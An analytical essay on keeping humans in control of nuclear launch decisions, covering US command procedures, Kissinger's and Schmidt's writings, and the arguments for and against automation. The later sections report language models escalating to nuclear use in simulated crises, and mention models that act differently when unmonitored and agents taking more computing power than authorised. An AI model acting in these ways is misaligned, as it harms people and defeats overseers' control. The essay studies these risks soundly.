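# Kissinger and Schmidt on Keeping Humans in Control of Nuclear Weapons

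## How a nuclear launch is decided, and what "a human in the loop" means

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, and wrote about nuclear strategy for more than sixty years. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress and published its final report in 2021. From that year on, both men argued that no machine should decide to use nuclear weapons. People usually shorten this demand to "a human in the loop". Its effect would depend on which part of a launch it covers.

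### Four steps from warning to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on the order. In the United States it comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Responding to an attack involves four steps: warning, advice, authorisation (the decision to use nuclear weapons) and execution.

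Machines do most of the warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority, says that radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can find an intercontinental missile in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch. The satellites and radars work on different physics, so a fault that causes a false reading in the first should not also cause one in the second. People become involved near the end of the step. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes staff who confirm the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then judges whether the data are valid. Even with these checks, the warning is not certain. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction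 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes a 2011 military instruction on missile warning, which acknowledges that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

If the warning looks credible, officers open an emergency conference and add increasingly senior people, ending with the president. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president straight away. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then briefs the president on strike options. Planners wrote most of these, and lawyers reviewed them, long before the crisis. They are listed in the "black book", which travels in a briefcase (the "football") that a military aide keeps near the president. A former aide compared the simplified list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Knight-Boyle reports that planners can build a new option on the spot, but only a small one in the time available. In exercises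 and real alerts from the preceding decade, Blair reports in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), notice often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line.

Only the president can authorise a nuclear launch. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit" and names an option. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Nixon's behaviour, told officers to bring any launch order to him or Kissinger for approval. In Blair's version, both men reportedly gave the instruction. The officers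 would have had no obligation to follow the instruction.

To carry out the order, the Pentagon's command centre turns it into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Each squadron of 50 silo-based missiles is controlled by five two-officer crews, and each crew votes to launch by turning its keys. Votes from two crews are enough, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. Silo missiles can leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either kind once launched.

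People act at every step of a launch today, but only the president has real discretion over whether to strike. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to refusal.

### How many minutes a president has

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, report that planners set aside at least five of those minutes for the launch sequence. A president who also wants radar to confirm what the satellites found must give up about ten more:

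30 minutes of flight − 5 to launch − 10 until radar confirmation = 15 minutes

Officers have to fit the rest of the assessment, the call to the president and the briefing into those fifteen minutes, and the president then has to choose and authenticate. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten minutes for the president's share, which is consistent with this total if the assessment and conference take at least five. These timings are rough because the steps overlap, and officers can call the president before any radar data arrives.

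Most other estimates are lower. Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote of a briefing as short as 30 seconds followed by six minutes or less to decide. Ronald Reagan also remembered six minutes "to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts more time for ruling out a false alarm and arrives at two to three minutes at best. A brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on reducing nuclear risk, gives the longest estimate, "at most twelve". The spread is unsurprising, because the procedures are secret and outsiders have to guess how long assessment takes. "Under ten minutes" is a fair working figure for a missile from Russia. A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive in fifteen minutes, which leaves ten for everything except the launch sequence.

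AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that hypersonic glide weapons cut it to less than ten because they get closer before sensors detect them. That is probably too strong as a general claim. A rocket booster launches the glide vehicle, and infrared satellites should detect that booster like any other. But the defender can't predict the vehicle's path as well, so it learns the target later.

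These figures all apply to launch on warning, in which a president fires the silo missiles after sensors report a missile attack and before the incoming warheads can destroy them. US officials usually call this option "launch under attack", and Falcone and colleagues date its adoption to 1979. Submarines at sea could retaliate much later. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a president who considers using nuclear weapons first, or during a regional war, may have days or weeks to deliberate.

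### What the phrase requires

A human is in the loop when a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The test is whether the action happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, it does not.

Some systems give a person only the power to interrupt, which specialists call having a human "on the loop". For example, a computer might transmit a launch order after a ten-minute countdown unless an officer cancels it. The officer still has real power over the outcome, but a cut telephone line or a moment of paralysis would now result in a launch, whereas it would prevent one if the officer's approval were required. This difference is modest in most settings but very large in a nuclear attack, which may kill or isolate the person who could cancel the order.

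"Human control" is a much looser phrase. Britain has promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, but that promise does not specify which actions need whose approval. Ministers could write the rules for an automatic system, switch it on, and truthfully say that they controlled it. Descriptions of the loop itself can be nearly as loose. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the premise of the loop as humans being the "authoritative and morally responsible decision-maker" on lethal force. This premise identifies who is responsible for a strike but does not explain how the loop works.

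Even the strict definition doesn't specify which steps count as "a given action". If only authorisation counts, the rule is narrow, and software may do anything before or after the president's decision but may not make it. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping used narrow wording in November 2024, when they spoke of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The rule is wider if all four steps count. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used wide wording when it promised to keep a person in the loop wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president on starting or ending nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers the work of the launch crews.

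The narrow rule would permit two imaginary machines that the wide rule forbids. The first fuses the satellite and radar data and sends an alert straight to the president, with no officer validating it. The second takes the president's authenticated order and fires the silo missiles without crews, which would remove the last people able to notice a forged order or refuse an illegal one. The wide rule still allows software at every step, but a person must approve the result before it moves on, roughly as warnings now have to pass voice checks and the NORAD commander's judgement.

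Some people who worked on the US policy openly favor the narrow rule. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong", because AI should help greatly with early warning. He thinks the president must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, but strictly only the first such decision; he expects leaders to delegate once nuclear weapons are flying. Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy on the National Security Council, imagines a president thirty years from now approving one strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would hit their targets without further approval. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Still, the narrow rule may amount to a single human approval at the start of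 a nuclear war, rather than approval of each strike.

### Three cases

A US president who orders a launch on warning is in the loop in both senses. The launch requires the president's order, officers have validated the warning, and crews turn the keys. But the definition sets no minimum for the time available or the quality of the information, and critics think the time pressure leaves the president little real choice. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the military had built procedures that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Defenders answer, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that the president can always wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Both sides agree that a human decides, but they disagree about how free the decision is.

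The Soviet Perimeter system is harder to classify. It was a "dead hand", meant to ensure retaliation even if the national leadership had died, and it entered service in the mid-1980s. Much of what the West knows about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it and later described it to Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. In his account, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Perimeter then monitored whether contact with the leadership still held and whether sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If contact had failed and explosions had occurred, a small duty crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Yarynich said planners had considered and rejected a version with no crew, but other accounts describe an automatic mode, and no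 public document settles the question.

On Yarynich's account, Perimeter had a human in the loop, because the command rockets waited for the crew to act. But authorisation was split between the leaders, who gave conditional permission before any attack, and junior officers, who took the final step afterwards, knowing little beyond what their instruments showed. Perimeter therefore satisfies a narrow rule that requires any human, but fails one that requires a national leader who knows of the attack. It probably fails the wide rule at the warning step too. Without the crew, the only human act would be switching the system on, which is a kind of human control but does not put a human in the loop. The United States also feared losing its leaders, and responded partly by delegating authority, which kept a human other than the president in the loop. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military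 commanders extensive authority to release nuclear weapons, Blair notes, and Washington rolled this back at the end of the Cold War.

Suppose that software scores the options in the black book against the president's aims, and the president approves the one at the top. This satisfies the narrow rule. It satisfies the wide rule, which requires a human to approve the advice as well, only if officers could check the ranking and reorder or discard it before the briefing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes an extreme case in which the chain has no people in it from the first sensor reading to a high-confidence recommendation. Such a chain "technically satisfies" a promise of a human in the loop, although the president has no information except what the chain supplied, and people tend to defer to computers.

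Presidents have always chosen from options that other people prepared, but a president can ask the head of Strategic Command why an option is on the list and whether the officers in the room agree. The inner workings of an advanced machine-learning system, by contrast, are mostly opaque even to specialists. Shanahan worries about a less visible problem, in which language models used for ordinary intelligence work outside the nuclear system influence an assessment that later reaches the president's conference. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study these indirect routes in advance, because there may be no time to ask about them during a crisis.

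## What Kissinger and Schmidt asked for, text by text

Kissinger and Schmidt set out their views on AI and nuclear weapons in a government report, two books, several magazine essays and a number of public talks, none of them definitive. The co-authors and wording vary. Some of these sources, but not all, include the demand that a human must authorise nuclear use. The clearest version is in the government report, which Kissinger did not sign.

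### A rule about who decides

NSCAI, the commission Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners asked the United States to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" ("employment" is the military's word for use). They wanted the statement in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, and they wanted the United States to press Russia, China and the other nuclear states for similar statements.

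None of this would have changed US policy. The commissioners cited a 2020 Pentagon handbook, under which nuclear use already "requires the explicit authorization of the President". They thought saying so publicly would give rivals less reason to fear a surprise strike by an AI-enabled American system and might lead them to make the same pledge, even though nobody could verify it.

The commission's proposed wording is looser than the American rule behind it, requiring only "human beings" where the handbook names the president. That makes sense for a pledge that governments with different chains of command would have to copy. But the wording doesn't specify how close to the launch the human decision has to come, so a dead-hand system like the Soviet Perimeter would comply, and perhaps even a version without a crew.

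It also covers only authorisation, so it is the narrow rule. In a footnote, the commissioners wrote that AI "should assist" with early warning and launch detection, and with combining data from several sensors, which might eliminate false alarms. They evidently saw no conflict between a human making the decision and software largely producing the warning.

They were more permissive still about other weapons, and opposed a global ban on autonomous ones. They judged that properly designed and tested systems could comply with the laws of war as long as a human commander or operator authorised their use, and would bring "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit". A commander could therefore approve the use of a machine that went on to choose its own targets, except with nuclear weapons, where the commissioners wanted a person to make the decision itself.

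### More time to decide

Kissinger became interested in AI by accident. He said he was trying to avoid a lecture on it when Schmidt, whom he didn't know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The two later started meeting regularly with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, and the three published *The Age of AI* in November 2021.

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, quotes the book's main demands at length in his review, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. In one passage he quotes, the three wrote that in a crisis "human beings must bear final responsibility for whether advanced weapons are ...". This is broader than the commission's rule, because "advanced weapons" could include cyberweapons and autonomous drones as well as nuclear missiles. It is also weaker, because a leader can bear responsibility for an automatic launch without having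 approved it. "Deployed" may also mean put in position rather than fired.

Another quoted sentence is stricter. The three wanted to prevent AIs that work faster than human decision-makers from taking "irretrievable actions with strategic consequences". A nuclear launch is the obvious example. Together, the two sentences come close to the commission's rule, though neither states it outright.

Noema put the heading "Keep Humans In The Loop" above these quotations, and a quick reader could take it for the book's own demand. Newsweek introduced an excerpt by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), by saying that the three "conclude that humans remain essential to the equation". Neither phrase specifies an action that a person must approve.

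The book goes further than the commission on time. It calls on the major technological powers to create "robust and accepted methods of maximizing decision time" in periods of high tension, and on adversaries to agree on a mechanism that would keep irrevocable decisions "at a pace conducive to human thought and deliberation". A rule about who authorises a launch does not give that person more time to decide. A president with six minutes to choose an option would fully satisfy the commission's wording, but six minutes hardly allows for deliberation.

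The quoted passages don't explain how anyone would get the extra minutes. Earlier or more reliable warning would add a few, and a state can do that engineering alone. Giving up launch on warning and relying on submarines to retaliate would add far more. But that means accepting the probable loss of the silo missiles in a real attack, and leaders might want something from the other side in return. In *The Age of AI*, a review with the same title as the book, the political scientist John Sutherlin (2023) made a similar complaint about the whole book. He responded to its statement that governments, universities and companies "should aim to establish limits" on AI with "I guess the question is 'How?'" His objection seems fair when applied to more decision time, which the authors themselves modestly called a "common conceptual goal".

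Their request for fail-safe reviews is more concrete. They wanted each nuclear state to examine the safeguards on its own forces and add protection against cyberattacks on command and control or early warning. Such protection is needed even when a human must authorise any launch, because an intruder could plant a false attack in the warning data and the president would then decide on forged evidence. A state can also carry out such a review without negotiating with anyone.

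The three rejected the idea that the United States and its allies should halt work on AI weapons, as Gizmodo noted in its coverage of the book, and they did not call for restraint in military AI generally. Schmidt's commission had taken much the same position eight months earlier. The three also proposed a campaign against the spread of dangerous AI, backed by "diplomacy and the threat of force".

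Schmidt gave his own account of the book's position on 20 December 2021, when he and Kissinger spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. He said that the most important worry in defence and treaties was "essentially launch on warning systems", and that these "are called automatic weapon systems". Launch-on-warning systems aren't usually called automatic, because the president still gives the order. Schmidt then described a different case, in which "the computer decides to start the war" because it has made a mistake. He thought an active cyberwar might leave no time for a human decision.

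If he meant a computer that launches weapons by itself, he was repeating the commission's rule, and on the official account of US policy Washington already complied. If he meant launch on warning, he was questioning an option that the United States has kept since 1979. The first reading fits better, because he summed up the issue as "essentially human control". The remedy he asked for was also mild. He said diplomats were not discussing the matter, and he wanted them to start before a catastrophe. He pointed out that Kissinger's generation had worked out its nuclear doctrines only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

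Kissinger agreed "strongly" that the discussion should begin soon, but he worried that a government warning a rival about a danger might teach the rival something it had not yet developed. For example, American officials might explain to Chinese officials how a certain kind of automated warning system can go wrong. If China had no such system, its engineers would learn that one is feasible, and they might also learn how to deceive the American one. Kissinger offered no solution, but he treated this as one of the "serious issues" that the talks would have to handle.

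Later in the session he said that "we should not abdicate the basic decision to artificial intelligence". He was answering an audience member who wondered whether AI would leave room in diplomacy for the personal connection between leaders that negotiations can depend on. His reply covered "all efforts" based on AI, and he added that he would favour using AI to answer some of her questions. So although the sentence sounds like a rule about nuclear launch when quoted alone, it is better evidence of his general attitude than of a specific nuclear demand.

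Kissinger said his "deepest concern" was that people would come to rely on AI for "the conceptual final thinking" and lose the habit of working through hard problems themselves. In a nuclear crisis, this worry is about advice more than authorisation. A president who approved a strike because of an AI's reasoning would have fully authorised it, but would still have relied on AI in the way Kissinger feared.

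### The essay that does not make the demand

Kissinger continued to speak and write about AI in the last year of his life. In May 2023, aged 99, he told CBS that the technology's speed would cause problems in a crisis, according to Bove's Fortune article *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of AI* (2023). That autumn, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published an essay in Foreign Affairs, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023).

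In this essay, Kissinger and Allison wrote at length about nuclear weapons, but mainly as a source of lessons for governing AI. They described how Washington and Moscow, while still enemies, learned to limit their arsenals and discourage other states from building their own. They asked in passing whether AI could "erode the nuclear deterrents" that support the present order. They did not propose a rule about who, or what, may authorise a launch, though people often credit the essay with demanding that humans control that decision.

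Kissinger and Allison first proposed a private conversation between Biden and Xi, which they hoped would take place around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each president would explain how he saw the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was keeping its companies from exporting the risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, and others who had thought about the implications of AI, would prepare the next round of talks. Kissinger and Allison modelled this group on "Track II" diplomacy, in which private citizens talk where officials can't or won't.

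At home they wanted a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including a requirement that companies stress-test new models for extreme risks before release. In the longer run, governments would negotiate an international framework and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

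Kissinger had made three of the 2023 essay's proposals two years earlier. When asked at the Council on Foreign Relations what to do about the uncertainties of AI, he suggested a national group of leading figures, studies by companies of the implications of their own discoveries, and a dialogue between states. He seems to have wanted above all to get the right people talking before anyone could know which restraints would work.

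The mistaken attribution is understandable because the essay's title refers to arms control, Kissinger was a famous nuclear strategist, and much of the text is nuclear history. The essay also urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI. In 2024 the two presidents issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which the Arms Control Association records in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and later readers could assume that the essay had proposed it.

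In the essay, Kissinger and Allison held up Schmidt's commission as the model for their own but did not repeat its nuclear recommendation. They also recalled that the Cold War rivals had found it worthwhile to tell each other about the practices and technologies that kept their weapons away from rogue actors. This partly answers Kissinger's worry about teaching an adversary. Sharing works best for locks and procedures that make a weapon harder to misuse, because each side gains when the other has them too. Sharing a detailed account of how a warning system fails would be much riskier.

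### Schmidt after Kissinger's death

Kissinger died in November 2023. The following autumn Schmidt wrote about military AI with Mark Milley, a retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024) mostly urges the Pentagon to buy drones and adopt AI faster, and it discloses that Schmidt has long invested in defence technology companies. It also recalls a night in 1983 when a Soviet system mistook light reflected off clouds for incoming missiles, and the officer on duty judged the alarm false. Milley and Schmidt warned that in the age of AI "there might not be a human to double-check ...".

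That officer's job was to assess a warning, not to authorise anything, so the danger that Milley and Schmidt described lies at the first of the four steps in a launch. The commission's rule would not have protected his post, because a state could replace him with software and still leave the decision to its leader. The example therefore supports the wide rule. Schmidt doesn't seem to have pointed out the difference, though it isn't necessarily a contradiction, since the wide rule also lets AI help with warning.

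Milley and Schmidt also gave an example of cursory human approval. They cited a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli program that identifies suspected militants for airstrikes, which said that people spent about 20 seconds authorising each attack. Those strikes had a human in the loop by any definition, but *The Age of AI* had asked for a pace that allows deliberation, which would rule out such quick approval.

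*Genesis*, the second book to carry both Kissinger's and Schmidt's names, appeared in November 2024 with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, as co-author. Kissinger had died about a year earlier, as Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. An extract in Foreign Affairs contains no rule that a human must authorise nuclear use. In it, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagined that people might come to accept AI as an impartial third party. Although imagining this does not amount to recommending it, it falls far short of insisting that the basic decision stay with people.

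Schmidt was more direct when he discussed the book with Allison at Harvard on 18 November 2024, two days after the Biden–Xi statement. According to Russia Matters' summary, *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), both men said the United States and China could agree to keep decisions on weapons deployment under human control. They argued that the "most obvious restriction" to agree on was one on "automatic weapon systems". Russia Matters describes this as a call to ban systems that make decisions independently.

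Schmidt probably still agreed with his commission, which opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, even though that description implies he had moved a long way from it. At the same event both speakers called for rebuilding national defences around autonomous systems, with Ukraine's drones as the example. In 2021 Schmidt had used "automatic weapon systems" to mean launch on warning, by which he apparently meant a computer that could start a war. If he meant the same thing in 2024, his position was consistent with the commission's, because he would accept drones that find their own targets but forbid a machine that launches a strategic attack. "Automatic weapon systems" is still a poor name for that prohibition, because a negotiator who took it literally would draft a very different treaty.

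By late 2025 Schmidt's attention had shifted to a broader loss of control. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a TIME essay for the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, he warned about models that behave differently when they believe no one is monitoring them, and about agents that take more computing power than their owners authorised. One of his examples is a business owner who leaves an agent running overnight to improve a supply chain. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, writing that the great powers agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium but that no equivalent exists for AI. He stated no rule about nuclear launch in the essay, and none appears in *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, almamater.at's account of his December 2025 conversation with Allison at Harvard. That conversation was about when to impose limits on AI that improves itself.

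The 2021 commission made the demand most precisely. It recommended that only human beings authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and it named the governments that should commit to this rule. Schmidt, as chairman, shares credit for the recommendation with the other commissioners. Kissinger has a weaker claim to having made the demand. *The Age of AI*, which he co-wrote, has a looser sentence about responsibility for "advanced weapons", and he left the rule out when he wrote about AI arms control without Schmidt.

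## The argument for a human decision, and the objections to it

Kissinger's and Schmidt's writings and remarks suggest four premises for leaving the decision to a human, though neither man set them out as a formal argument. The premises are that machines act faster than people can judge, that a machine's judgement in a nuclear crisis can't be trusted, that deterrence is safer when people decide, and that a person who decides will catch the machine's mistakes. The last premise is probably the weakest, but the case depends on it most, because a person who only repeats the machine's answer adds nothing but delay.

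### Machines act faster than people can judge

In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite the crash as a warning about nuclear automation, because a machine may complete a mistake before anyone notices. The market recovered, but nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

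Supporters of automation agree that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones may leave leaders too little time to respond, but conclude that a machine should respond for them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a country fears it could not retaliate without automation, the more attractive automation looks.

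That fear depends much more on whether a country's forces would survive an attack than on how long a missile takes to arrive. A country with submarines at sea doesn't need launch on warning, so even a very short flight time doesn't force it to automate. A country with few survivable weapons has a harder problem, but it can authorize officers outside the capital to retaliate, as the United States did in the Cold War. Short flight times therefore make automation tempting for some countries, but probably no country needs it.

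Schmidt worried more about cyberattack, which he thought might leave no time for a human decision. He was right about defending networks, where software often has to block an intruder before a person could react. But a cyberattack doesn't destroy a missile in its silo, so there is usually no need to answer it with a nuclear launch within seconds. The decision is harder when an attack seems about to cut leaders off from their forces, because they may feel they must launch now or lose the chance. Even then, an automatic launch system would be a strange remedy. Schwartz and Horowitz list hacking among its main dangers, since an intruder could use it to start a war or block retaliation. The threat of cyberattack is a good reason to automate network defence and build backup communications, but it also makes automating the launch more dangerous.

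AI may also be adding time pressure by speeding up conventional war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find and select targets. With it, twenty people in one Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders still make the decisions, but a war fought at that pace could bring two nuclear powers to the point of using nuclear weapons before their leaders have had much time to think.

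### A machine's judgement in a nuclear crisis can't be trusted

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and there are no examples of a war between nuclear powers. Schwartz and Horowitz add that these systems are opaque, so engineers may not find an error in advance.

One objection is that people aren't reliable either. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, describes how bias and emotion can distort a leader's choices under extreme pressure. No living leader has managed a nuclear war, so leaders and machines both lack experience. The comparison has to rest on how machines behave in simulated crises, which researchers examined in several large tests in 2026.

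In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. He ran 21 games: six for each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and one for each model against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

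The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

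In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A president facing a missile warning has a deadline, so a model that looked restrained in tests without one might not stay restrained in a real crisis. The games also include a clear case of a machine being misled. After GPT-5.2 had built a record of restraint over 18 turns, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the next turn, as a human opponent might also have done, but GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes.

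The 95% figure comes from a game that rewards escalation, so it does not show that a model advising a real government would nearly always recommend nuclear use. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and enough territory wins the game outright. Deaths are not part of the victory conditions. No people played the game, so nobody knows how often human players would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample.

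A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, in many variants, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. They chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

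Part of the gap between the two results is arithmetic. Payne counted games, and each game contained about 31 separate choices. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the gap presumably comes from Payne's rules, the interaction between opponents and the different models.

For a government thinking of relying on such a model, inconsistency may be a bigger concern than aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. Models also picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States, though some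 of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a nuclear power that was already winning against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. It launched in 40% of the 30 English runs and in none of the 30 Japanese runs. Launching always wins in this game, and five of the nine models tested launched in nearly every condition, so the rates are weak evidence about real advice. But a recommendation on nuclear war shouldn't depend on which language the staff used to ask for it.

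None of these experiments shows that machines judge worse than people. The closest comparison is an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues about a US–China conflict, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. So the premise holds in a modest form. Anyone who wants to hand over the decision needs evidence that a machine would do better than a president, and no one can get much of that evidence without testing the machine in real nuclear crises. The weaknesses of human leaders don't show that a machine would choose well, though they are a good reason to give leaders better advice and more checks.

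### Deterrence is safer when people decide

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs a dead hand, a system that would retaliate automatically if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe its purpose as deterring a nuclear attack on Washington. The argument is that an enemy might attack the capital if it believed that killing the president and his successors would prevent retaliation, but would gain nothing by killing them if a machine would retaliate anyway.

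This argument is strongest for a state that has no other way to guarantee retaliation. The United States already has submarines and could again delegate authority to officers.

A dead hand also lowers one risk but raises another. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of an attack on the leadership from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but launches by mistake once every 1,000 years. Over 2,000 years, it would prevent one war and cause two. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But warning systems produced several false alarms in the Cold War, while no nuclear state has tried to destroy another's leadership with a surprise strike. That record suggests that a dead hand would add little to existing deterrence, and that false alarms are the more pressing danger.

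Schwartz and Horowitz raise a different problem for the premise. They argue that automation could make nuclear threats more useful for coercion, or changing what another state does. They compare nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. A leader who threatens nuclear war can normally back down, and everyone knows it. If he has switched on an automatic launch system, backing down is harder and the threat is easier to believe.

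They tested this idea in survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public, and registered their plans in advance. Respondents considered a future scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. The experiments compared threats that Russia had automated with threats that it had not. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or made people more willing to back down, but in the journal article Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

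The effect may also be weaker in a real crisis. Researchers can stipulate in a survey that the system is automatic, but a real government would have to convince its rival that it was on and that nobody could turn it off. The rival would know that the government had good reasons to keep a secret off switch.

Even if the effect is large, it shows only that automation makes the threat work better, not that it makes the world safer. An automated threat is persuasive because it makes war more likely if the other side refuses to yield, and in this scenario it helps the invader. If NATO also automated its promise to defend Estonia, neither side could back down. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call such systems extremely dangerous and don't recommend that states build them.

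So the premise is probably true for the world as a whole but may not be true for every state. A government that keeps people in charge may give up some bargaining power, and it has more reason to accept that loss if its rivals do the same. It therefore matters whether anyone can verify a promise of human control.

### A person who decides will catch the machine's mistakes

The best evidence for this premise is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, which Milley and Schmidt recalled. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction because the number of missiles was oddly low and the early-warning radars had not detected them. He reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz think that reporting an attack could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate at once. That is plausible, although officers above Petrov might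 have had doubts too.

An engineer could have programmed a computer to compare the satellite and radar data. The engineer would have had more trouble anticipating Petrov's other reason, which came from his general understanding of how a nuclear war would start.

But Petrov may not have been typical. People who work with automated systems often show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or act on a false one. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people make more of these errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better warning systems could therefore weaken the human check on them, because an officer whose system has been right for twenty years may find it very hard to believe that it is wrong.

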